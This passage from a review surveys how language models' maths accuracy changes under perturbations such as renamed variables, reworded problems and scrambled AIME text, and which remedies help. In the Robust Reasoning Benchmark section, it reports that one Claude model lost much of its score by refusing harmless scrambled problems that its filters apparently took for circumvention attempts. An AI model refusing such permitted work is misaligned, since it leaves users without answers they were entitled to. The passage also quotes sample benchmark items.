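| A fall on newly generated problems as they get longer | Memorised problems | Random sums that Wu and colleagues gave to Qwen2.5 |
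| A correct formula with a wrong result | Misapplied method and lost names, in that solution | Fabian's shopping |
| A fall after renaming alone | Weak arithmetic and harder mathematics | Putnam problems with garbled names |

A fall in accuracy could be due to chance unless it is larger than the difference between repeat runs. On the hard variants in *MATH-Perturb*, accuracy would fall whether models misapplied methods or found the problems more difficult, so someone has to read the solutions to tell these causes apart.

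Activation patching can help locate the fault by copying an internal state from the model's run on a prompt it solved into its run on the changed prompt. If this restores the right answer and a random state does not, the layers after the patch can still finish the problem, so the fault must lie earlier. Whether that fault is a lost name or the wrong method depends on what differed between the two prompts.

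## Do newer and larger models break less?

Newer models break less than older ones on most published tests. Training models to reason at length seems to account for more of the improvement than increasing their size, which helps mainly among small models. Part of the apparent improvement is not real, because researchers often test strong models on problems that are too easy for them.

### Scrambled AIME problems

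The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (April 2026) shows one of the widest gaps between leading and open models. Pavel Golikov and colleagues used a program to rewrite each of the 60 problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 in 13 ways. The numbers, conditions and answers stay the same, and a script can reverse every rewrite. For all but one kind of rewrite, the prompt explains how to undo the change.

| Group | Rewrites | What the model has to do |
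|---|---|---|
| Substituted words | Double negatives; opposites ("most" means "least"); meaningless wrappers | Keep track of definitions |
| Two problems mixed together | By line, by word, by letter | Pick out one problem |
| Reversed text | Order of sentences, of words, of letters within words | Restore the order |
| Text laid out in a grid | Zigzag, rectangle, two winding paths | Follow the path and rebuild the text |

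GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Among the five open models, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 47% and Nemotron-7B's by 53%. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. These refusals would leave a user without an answer, but they don't measure Claude's mathematical ability.

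Substituted words most closely resemble the symbol changes in other studies. Wrappers, for example, turn p² into 7(p)^9(2), and the model has to treat 7(p) as p and 9(2) as 2 while solving the problem. All eight models did relatively well on this group of changes.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from rewrites that test decoding. Six of the 13 require a model to rearrange individual letters, which is hard for models that receive text in larger chunks. A model that failed all six and was unaffected by the other seven would show an average drop of 6/13, or 46%, without any weakness in mathematics. Qwen didn't match this pattern exactly, but it scored 0% on the zigzag and on problems mixed letter by letter. Gemini scored 99% on AIME 2024 when the text wound back and forth along the rows of a grid, and 65% when it wound up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference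 must come from reading the grid.

Small differences in decoding skill can also look like large differences in robustness. A model that places 99% of letters correctly decodes a 300-letter problem perfectly only 5% of the time, while one that places 99.9% correctly does so 74% of the time. Some mistakes are harmless, but a wrong digit changes the problem. The benchmark scores only the final answer, so it would be useful to also ask the models to write out the decoded problem. It also counts any response that reaches 32,000 tokens as a failure. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangles and solved none of them, so many of its attempts probably reached that limit.

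*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* describes these rewrites as adversarial encodings rather than natural variation. They are also a weak test of memorisation, because a model can still recall the answer to a famous problem if it decodes enough of the text to recognise it.

In a second experiment, which required no decoding, Golikov and colleagues put several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse when other problems came first, while the closed models were less affected. Larger open models were not clearly less affected than smaller ones.

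### New wording with the same numbers

Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, had Claude and Gemini models rewrite 130 high-school competition problems in ways a teacher might. Half the problems came from the MATH benchmark and half from other past contests. Each problem has four variants, which change the story and phrasing but keep the numbers and answer. The variants also rename the variable, so they don't test wording alone.

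Across 34 models, accuracy fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points, close to the drop from renaming variables in Putnam problems. The small OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B lost the most, at 11.5 points. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose slightly from 96.1%.

The researchers checked the variants by hand, but their main example has a flaw. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali gained 4x dogs or if x of Nate's dogs moved to Denali. This means (16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x), so x = 5. In the variant, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies, and Bob may give y signed copies to Alice. But signed copies don't add to Alice's first editions, so the second ratio becomes 16/(12 − y) and the correct answer is y = 8, while the answer key still gives 5.

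Kirtane and colleagues chose this kind of rewrite after a trial on one problem. In all five runs, OpenAI's o1-mini solved the original and a version with only the variable renamed, but it never solved the full rewrite. The trial probably used the dog-walking problem, because that is the only one printed in every version. If so, o1-mini may have failed the full rewrite because it read the question carefully.

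### The earlier results side by side

The table shows two results from each of seven studies. The families listed are examples, and "OpenAI" covers GPT models and o-series reasoning models. Each cell gives accuracy on the original problems, then the drop in percentage points.

| Study | Families include | Change | Lower-scoring model | Higher-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | Gemma, Llama, OpenAI, Phi | Names and numbers | Phi-2: 53.0%, 11.6 | GPT-4o: 95.0%, 0.1 |
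| Hao and colleagues | Claude, Gemini, Grok, OpenAI | Misleading variable names | Average of 18 models: 28.3%, 2.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 78.4%, 5.6 |
| Shalyt and colleagues | DeepSeek, Gemini, Gemma, OpenAI | Letters, numbers and equivalent forms | GPT-4o: 40%, 23.2 | o4-mini: 95%, 16.9 |
| Yao and colleagues | DeepSeek, Qwen | Numbers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: 36.9%, 14.2 | DAPO-Qwen-32B: 92.3%, 6.6 |
| *SciDA* | Gemini, OpenAI | Numbers | GPT-4o: 27.5%, 15.4 | o3: 52.2%, 15.3 |
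| Kirtane and colleagues | Claude, Gemini, OpenAI, Qwen | Wording and variable names | OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B: 75.4%, 11.5 | GPT-5: 97.7%, 0.8 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, OpenAI | Symbols | Claude Opus 5: 82.7%, 4.5 | GPT-5.6: 89.5%, 9.4 |

Each row measures a different change, so GPT-5.6's 9.4-point loss in 2026 and GPT-4o's 0.1-point loss in 2024 don't show that models got worse. Within a row, the stronger model lost clearly fewer points in four studies, about the same number in one and more in two. The models in each row differ in size, age and training at once, so separating the effects of these factors requires comparing more similar models.

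### Size

The open models in *MathRobust-LV* range from under 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Grouping them by size gives these average drops:

| Parameters | Number of models | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 billion | 10 | 4.0 points |
| 7 to 15 billion | 12 | 1.5 points |
| 30 to 71 billion | 7 | 2.3 points |

The smallest models did worst, but there is no sign of improvement beyond 7 billion parameters. The difference between the last two groups is too small to mean much. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a score based on 100 templates with 20 variants each had a standard error of 2.3 points, and halving that error would take about 400 templates. Comparing each variant with its own original reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

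Two other papers report similar results. In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote MATH problems and kept only those whose answers a proof-checking program had verified. Smaller models tended to lose more accuracy, with Qwen2-1.5B down 21 points on the easiest level, although some models improved. *Magenta* (2026) reports that paraphrasing AIME 2026 lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model from 80.0% to 70.0% and that of the 375-billion-parameter one from 90.0% to 86.7%. These drops amount to three problems and one problem, so the threefold difference is weak evidence that the larger model is more robust.

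Models of similar size can also differ in robustness. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) searched GSM-Symbolic templates for variants that a model would fail. Accuracy on the variants it found was 9.0% lower than on the originals for Qwen-2.5-72B and 2.3% lower for Llama-3.1-70B.

### Generation

Microsoft's small Phi models can be roughly compared across generations because they all have about 3 to 4 billion parameters. On GSM-Symbolic, Phi-2 lost 11.6 points and Phi-3.5-mini lost 5.9 in the original study. When Kirtane and colleagues ran the same benchmark, Phi-4-mini lost 2.7 points, and a version trained to reason gained 3.0. The loss also shrank between Qwen models, from 6.7 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 3.7 for the newer Qwen3-4B.

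The two studies used different prompts, and Kirtane and colleagues compared the variants with the whole GSM8K test set, not only the 100 problems used to make the templates. GSM-Symbolic has been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on some of its variants. Even so, the small drops are consistent with Kutakh's test of Claude Haiku 4.5, in which only 1.8% of problems broke when their names and numbers changed.

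### Training to reason

*MathRobust-LV* includes three pairs of models in which both models share a base but only one was trained to reason at length. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original problems, then on the variants.

| Base | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 26.8%, 28.7% | 70.0%, 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4%, 24.2% | 65.3%, 65.0% |
| Phi-4 | 48.3%, 48.6% | 81.5%, 78.5% |

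The reasoning versions solved 30 to 41 percentage points more of the variants than the ordinary versions did, so they are the better choice for reworded problems. The ordinary versions look more robust when judged only by the drop in accuracy, because none of them got worse on the variants.

Kirtane and colleagues write that scores generally drop more for Qwen's "Thinking" models than for its other models. Their table has only two such pairs, and only one fits this claim. The 30-billion-parameter Thinking model lost 5.1 points and its counterpart lost 1.1, but the 4-billion-parameter Thinking model lost 2.8 and its counterpart lost 5.2. The study also limited responses to about 14,000 tokens, which may have cut off models that write long reasoning.

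In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the same models at different stages of training. They wrote three paraphrases of each of 100 AMC and AIME problems and gave every model 16 attempts at each paraphrase. A problem counts as fragile if the model solved at least one paraphrase but failed all 16 attempts at another. The table shows fragile problems as a share of those the model solved in at least one paraphrase.

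| Model | Base | After training on a stronger model's solutions | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 23% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 20% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 77% | 54% | 56% |

Training made far more difference than doubling the size from 4 to 8 billion parameters. The kind of training may matter too. The released Qwen models were also trained on their own attempts, guided by a larger Qwen model. DeepSeek's released model was instead trained with reinforcement learning, and it was no less fragile than the version trained only on solutions. These are different model families, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning was the reason.

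The fragility score also falls when a model gets better at mathematics. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, however the problem is worded. It then has a 56% chance of solving a given paraphrase at least once in 16 attempts, and about 81% of the problems it solves will count as fragile by chance alone. If the chance per attempt is 30%, only about 1% will. Some of Qwen's improvement therefore probably reflects greater skill rather than less sensitivity to wording.

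Reasoning models clearly outperformed other models on the equivalent forms in ASyMOB, which supports the idea that working through a problem at length helps. But longer working made several models worse on Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles.

### The ceiling effect

A model can look robust because the problems are easy for it. Suppose a change halves the odds of a right answer. A model that solved 99% of the original problems will solve 98% of the variants, while one that solved 80% will fall to 67%, one that solved 50% to 33%, and one that solved 10% to 5%. The odds fall by the same factor in every case, but accuracy drops most for models whose original scores were near the middle of the range.

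A test can reveal little about robustness when a model solves almost every problem. In *MathRobust-LV*, GPT-5 failed 3 of the 130 originals and 16 of the 520 variants, which is equivalent to 4 in 130, or one more than on the originals.

Comparing the two halves of the same benchmark is more useful. The problems from outside MATH were much harder for most models, even though the sources rate them at a similar level. Claude Opus lost 0.4 points on the MATH half and 6.1 on the other half, while Qwen3-4B lost 0.7 and 9.6. The 20 models that solved more than 90% of the MATH originals lost an average of 1.9 and 3.2 points, so the difference is modest, and some models show the opposite pattern.

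Mistakes in the answer key also matter more when a model's accuracy is close to 100%. *RePro* reports that three earlier methods of rewriting MATH problems gave wrong reference answers 13% to 20% of the time. A perfect solver would lose about that much accuracy on such a set, so wrong reference answers could explain the whole drop for a model that solves nearly everything.

A model with high accuracy on the originals can still do much worse on the variants if they are hard enough. For example, o4-mini solved 95% of the ASyMOB seeds but scored 17 points lower on the full set. But measuring robustness without adding difficulty requires originals that a model solves only some of the time, and these are becoming scarce. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT, another contest, and describes such tests as no longer useful for comparing leading models.

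*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of lower scores on single olympiad problems after changes to their text. GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% on one problem after rephrasing, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 60% to 30% on another after typing errors, and Qwen3.5 from 60% to 20% on a third after renaming. The researchers chose these examples to show that the method can find failures, so the examples don't indicate how common such failures are. All the scores are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts at each version. With ten attempts, a fall from 100% to 60% would happen by chance about 4% of the time, even if the examples hadn't been selected.

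Searching for variants that a model gets wrong can also reveal failures hidden by a small average drop in accuracy. Mondorf and colleagues changed one name or number at a time and kept the variants whose solutions differed most from the model's usual correct ones. Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy fell by 2.2% on randomly chosen variants and by 9.0% on those found by the search. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the drops were 9.7% and 17.6%. The search figures, like MaSTer's, describe worst cases rather than typical ones.

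### The current leaders

The newest models in the table, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, are older than the current leaders, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The closest evidence on this newer generation comes from puzzles. *SpaceAct* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on the usual four-disk Tower of Hanoi and on a version in which the smallest disk can't move directly between two of the pegs. This restriction raises the minimum number of moves from 15 to 17. All ten models solved both versions, which is encouraging given how badly earlier models did on altered puzzles. But because they all succeeded, the test can't show which models are more robust.

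Leading models can also solve hard problems that are new to them. For FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, mathematicians wrote new problems whose answers are exact numbers with about 20 or more digits, so models cannot realistically guess them. One of the problem-writers recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that models' scores were indistinguishable from zero in April 2025. By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable had reached 90%, and OpenAI's latest models score a little higher.

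A model can't score 90% on new problems just by recalling answers to old ones, although it may well be using methods it learned from them. The score also puts some limit on how inconsistent the model is likely to be, because each problem is one of many versions its author could have written, and a model that failed a third of ordinary versions would be unlikely to solve 90% of the problems. But authors choose clear names and sensible numbers, so the score is little evidence of how the model handles garbled names or redefined symbols. And because each problem has only one version, nobody can check whether the model would still solve it after a change.

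A model that solves a new problem once may not solve it reliably. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra settled two of 68 open conjectures with one attempt at each. It settled three more in further attempts, some of which used larger budgets or a different set-up. None of the five had a published solution that the model could have recalled.

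## What makes models more robust?

No remedy tested so far prevents every kind of failure. Running code removes arithmetic slips, and a specially designed network can keep renamed symbols from changing its answers, but neither corrects a wrong method. Extra training helps more broadly, although few experiments check whether training on one kind of change helps with another. Users can also rewrite a problem or compare answers to several versions of it, which catches some errors but takes more computation.

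### Letting the model run code

A model that writes 2π√(2.37/9.81) as a line of Python will get 3.09 s, because the computer does the arithmetic. Python won't catch a unit error, so if the model forgets to convert 200 cm to metres, the result will be 28.4 s.

Kutakh tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and changed *GSM-Symbolic* problems, using three methods. The model wrote its working in ordinary language, wrote a single Python program, or wrote code in steps and received each result before continuing.

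| Method | Originals | Variants | Drop | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written working | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.3 points | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 1.7 points | 31 | 14 |
| Code in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 1.4 points | 25 | 11 |

The differences between the methods were not statistically significant (p = .096), and much of the gap in the number of broken problems comes from one template. In that template, Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn, then buys 60 cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The wording is ambiguous, since he could have bought 40 fewer corns than the 60 new cannolis or than all 100. Both code methods failed 9 of the template's 11 variants, while written working failed 2. Without this template, written working and code in steps would each have broken about 16 problems, and the single program about 22.

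In another template, the code ran correctly but the set-up was wrong. Mike writes to three pen pals, and the task is to find how many hours he spends writing each week. Code in steps gave 6 hours instead of 3 on all eight copies of the original, apparently because the model also counted the letters Mike received. Seeing the result of each step didn't help, because the code ran without an error.

All three methods also failed every version of a problem about filling a 111-foot flower bed, but the answer key seems to be wrong. The plants are a foot wide with 1.5 feet between them, so 45 fit. The key's answer of $342 implies 74 plants, the result of dividing 111 by 1.5 without counting the plants' width. The models' answer of about $162 implies 44 plants, only one too few.

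Code helps more when arithmetic is a model's weak point. Kutakh cites a 2023 study in which much larger numbers lowered accuracy by about 70% with written working and 14.3% with code. On ASyMOB, code helped weaker models mostly with numbers and did little for the strongest models. But *AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) found no advantage for code on *GSM-Symbolic* variants with the small Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 86.7% with code and 87.7% with written working.

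### Producing variants for training

Developers can train a model on many versions of each problem instead of correcting its mistakes afterwards. *Executable Functional Abstractions* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write programs that generate numeric variants of competition problems. Automatic tests reject programs that crash, never vary the numbers or fail to reproduce the original answer.

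These tests can miss mistakes that affect only the new versions. One published program that passed them starts from (9 × 10⁸) ÷ (3 × 10³), draws new values at random and drops any decimal part of the answer. That works for the original answer, 300,000, but for (5 × 10³) ÷ (2 × 10⁴) the program would give 0 instead of 0.25.

The variants still helped when Khan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 7,500 problems from the MATH benchmark, with and without one variant of each. They raised accuracy from 24.3% to 26.1% on MATH-500 and by about as much on two sets of MATH problems with changed numbers. In a smaller run, adding 2,500 variants to 2,500 problems raised the MATH-500 score from 22.4% to 24.3%, the same as training on all 7,500 originals. Variants can therefore be an easy substitute for new problems. But since the model improved about equally on ordinary and renumbered problems, there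 is little sign that it became more robust rather than just more accurate overall.

Formula rewriters vary the notation instead. Drechsel, Reusch and Herbold (2025), in *MAMUT*, describe a program that works in three steps:

1. It converts a formula from LaTeX, the code used to typeset mathematics, into a tree of operations.
2. It replaces some of the variables and function names, using the same replacements throughout a text.
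3. It converts the tree back into LaTeX with randomly chosen notation, so a² may become a·a and the two sides of an equation may swap.

A program used by Drechsel and colleagues renames the variables in a formula and rearranges its terms. For example, (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² might become c² + d² + 2dc = (d + c)². The program also makes similar-looking false versions, such as (c + b)² = a² + 2cb + b², where only some of the a's have changed, so a model can practise telling true formulas from false ones. The researchers generated four datasets with between 3 and 24 million entries each, but they did not train a model on them to measure the effect. The new names are mostly conventional letters, such as i, j and k for indices, so the data would give little practice with names like "qzxwvtnp".

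### Does the gain carry over to other changes?

*AbstRaL* gives some of the most useful evidence, because it tests models on kinds of change absent from their training data. Gao and colleagues trained models to solve school problems with symbols in place of numbers. For example, if Li is 12 and Jung is 2 years older, the model writes Jung's age as in0 + in1, and SymPy inserts the numbers to get 14. They first trained the model on solutions rewritten in this form, then used reinforcement learning to reward right answers and formulas close to the reference.

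The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems.

| Method | Originals | New numbers | Rephrased | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | 91.8% | 84.1% | 90.5% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 93.4% | 86.0% | 90.4% | 81.5% |
| AbstRaL | 89.2% | 89.1% | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| AbstRaL with simpler working | 88.6% | 88.4% | 89.8% | 66.8% |

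Changing the numbers in problems lowered accuracy by 7.4 points after ordinary reinforcement learning, but by only 0.1 points after AbstRaL. More than half of this difference comes from AbstRaL's lower score on the original problems, and the rest from its 3.1-point higher score on the renumbered ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that the other methods may benefit from exposure to the original problems during training.

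The gain was much smaller with irrelevant clauses, where AbstRaL beat ordinary reinforcement learning by only 0.8 points. AbstRaL solutions usually list the sub-questions first and quote the relevant facts at each step, and these features, rather than the use of symbols, helped with irrelevant clauses. Removing them from the training solutions lowered accuracy with irrelevant clauses to 66.8% but hardly changed the other scores. The much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B benefited more widely. Compared with prompting, AbstRaL raised its accuracy from 42.4% to 46.7% on the original problems, from 34.8% to 46.7% with new numbers and from 22.7% to 36.5% with irrelevant clauses.

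Training on ordinary solutions can also help with changes that a model has not practised. In experiments by Li and colleagues, Qwen models became more consistent across both new numbers and paraphrases. Training mostly in English also raised scores in all eight other languages tested, by 4 to 49 points, although Swahili stayed far behind. The models had become better at mathematics in general, so these gains don't measure robustness alone.

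Reinforcement learning can make models less robust. According to *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026), it often made two models more accurate on familiar kinds of questions about images but increased their average losses in stress tests.

A direct test would be to train one model on renamed problems and another on renumbered ones, then evaluate each on the other kind. None of these studies did that. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) comes close. It trains programming models separately on many kinds of altered text, but tests each one only on alterations at the same level as those in its training data.

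### A network that ignores names

Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, changed the transformer's design so that variable names cannot affect its answers. Their network makes one copy of the input, called a stream, for each interchangeable symbol. In each stream, the network marks the symbol it was made for with a star and replaces all other interchangeable symbols with the same box.

Suppose the task is to choose true or false for a and b so that "a and not b" is true. The streams are:

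- for a: ★ and not □
- for b: □ and not ★

The network processes a and b in separate streams with the same weights, and averages the streams to share information. It then scores each symbol using that symbol's stream. For the problem "a and not b", a should be true and b false. If the names are swapped, the problem becomes "b and not a". The two streams change places but the calculations stay the same, so the answer becomes b true and a false. Işık and Li prove that any renaming of the symbols changes the answer in the same way. The proof assumes that the order of addition doesn't affect a sum, which is only approximately true in floating-point arithmetic, but the network was perfectly consistent in their tests.

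The new network was tested on copying sequences, logic formulas and formulas about events over time. In one experiment, the symbols in the training examples always appeared in the same order. An ordinary transformer solved only 41.6% of logic formulas in the usual test, while the new network solved 98.0%. An ordinary transformer that used random renaming solved 93.9%, so varying the names recovered most of the loss without a new design.

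A model can give inconsistent answers that are still correct. GPT-5.2 solved 99.7% of the logic formulas, but its consistency score with five symbols was only 1%. There are 120 ways to rearrange five names, so this score means that it gave about 119 different answers to essentially the same formula. Many formulas have several correct answers, so nearly all of these could be right. The small network did better on formulas about time, solving 98.2% compared with GPT-5.2's 86.8%.

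This design is hard to apply to ordinary text because someone has to specify which symbols are interchangeable, and names often carry information. If a pendulum problem gives no value for g, a solver knows to use 9.81 m/s² only because g conventionally stands for gravitational acceleration. A network that treated g as an arbitrary symbol would lose that clue. The letters e and i are also difficult because each can be a variable or a constant, and *MAMUT* has to guess which from the context.

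The network also can't introduce a new interchangeable symbol, as a person does when substituting u = x² in an integral. Its running time and memory use grow with the number of symbols. The tests used at most ten symbols, while a program or proof may contain hundreds. Işık and Li converted ordinary trained transformers to a simpler version of the design, but accuracy on logic formulas fell from 95.6% to 90.6% even after five rounds of further training.

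### Rewriting the problem before solving it

People who use an existing model can give it a problem in more familiar notation. For the pendulum, they would change "violin" back to L and 200 cm to 2.00 m. Hao and colleagues ran the closest test for renamed variables, but their trial was small and o3's improvement could be chance. *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) has the model rewrite a question in whatever way makes it easier to solve. The model can introduce mistakes when it does this, so it is safer to let a program rename the variables and convert the units.

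Models can also solve a problem in letters and insert the numbers at the end. The choice of letters seems to matter little. When Cheng and colleagues reversed the order of the letters or picked them at random, two small models set up word problems about as well as before. But models may need careful training to work this way. In *AbstRaL*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 78.5% of *GSM-Symbolic* variants after training on symbolic solutions without reinforcement learning, compared with 87.7% in the ordinary way.

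Working backwards from the goal before solving a problem forwards may help too. *Reason from Future* (2025) reports that this raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on *GSM-Symbolic*, although the model still did worse on the variants than on the originals.

### Comparing answers to several versions

A user can also give the model two versions of a problem and compare the answers. Suppose one version of the pendulum problem calls the length L and gravity g, and another calls them q and h. The model answers the first correctly with 2.84 s, but in the second it confuses the symbols, calculates 2π√(h/q) and gets 13.9 s. Renaming the symbols shouldn't change the answer, so at least one answer must be wrong. The user can tell from the units that the second is wrong, because √(h/q) is measured in 1/s instead of seconds.

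Suppose the pendulum starts at 60° in both versions. The model uses the small-swing formula and gets 2.84 s both times, but the true period is about 3.04 s. The answers agree because the model uses the same wrong formula, and changing the names doesn't correct it.

Shared mistakes like this limit how much comparing answers can help. Suppose a model makes the same mistake in every version of 10% of problems. On the other 90%, it has an independent 10% chance of a slip in each version. A single answer is then right 81% of the time. If two answers agree, they are right about 88% of the time, ignoring slips that happen to match. A vote among very many versions would be right only 90% of the time.

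In *Finding the Cracks*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often agreement between answers to different wordings of a problem is misleading. They had Llama-3.1-8B solve GSM8K problems and five rewordings of each. More than 90% of correct solutions matched the answer to at least one rewording, but so did about 30% of wrong ones. The solutions to the different wordings all continued from the same opening, which probably made shared mistakes more common.

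The full method uses rewordings of the question to find a word where a solution may have gone wrong, tries ten alternatives to that word and continues the solution from each. It then keeps the answer that agrees best across the original question and four rewordings. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, GSM-Hard (a version with larger numbers) and MATH-500.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | MATH-500 |
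|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 77.4% | 28.0% | 31.0% |
| Vote among 48 solutions | 80.6% | 31.8% | 37.8% |
| Alternative words, then a vote | 87.2% | 47.4% | 48.2% |
| Alternative words, then agreement across rewordings | 88.2% | 49.7% | 50.0% |

Most of the improvement came from trying alternative words. Checking agreement across rewordings, instead of taking a vote on the original question, added only 1 to 2.4 points. On GSM8K, the full method took about six to eight times as long as generating a single solution.

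To show that different wordings help, researchers have to compare attempts at those wordings with the same number of attempts at the original. *RM-PoT* (2025) does this by dividing a fixed number of attempts among several rewordings before taking a vote. The attempts at the original need some randomness, because a model that uses greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels will give the same answer every time.

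Comparison is also less useful if a rewording changes the problem. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of instructions for robots, found that 78 of 240 rewordings changed the task, even though a language model had approved them. A program that only renames variables would avoid most such mistakes. None of these studies measures how many errors a comparison of renamed or renumbered mathematics problems would catch.

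When the method may be wrong, solving the problem a different way is a better check than renaming its symbols. For the pendulum released from 60°, the model could write a program that simulates the swing in small time steps. A correct simulation would give 3.04 s and expose the mistake the model made in both renamed versions.
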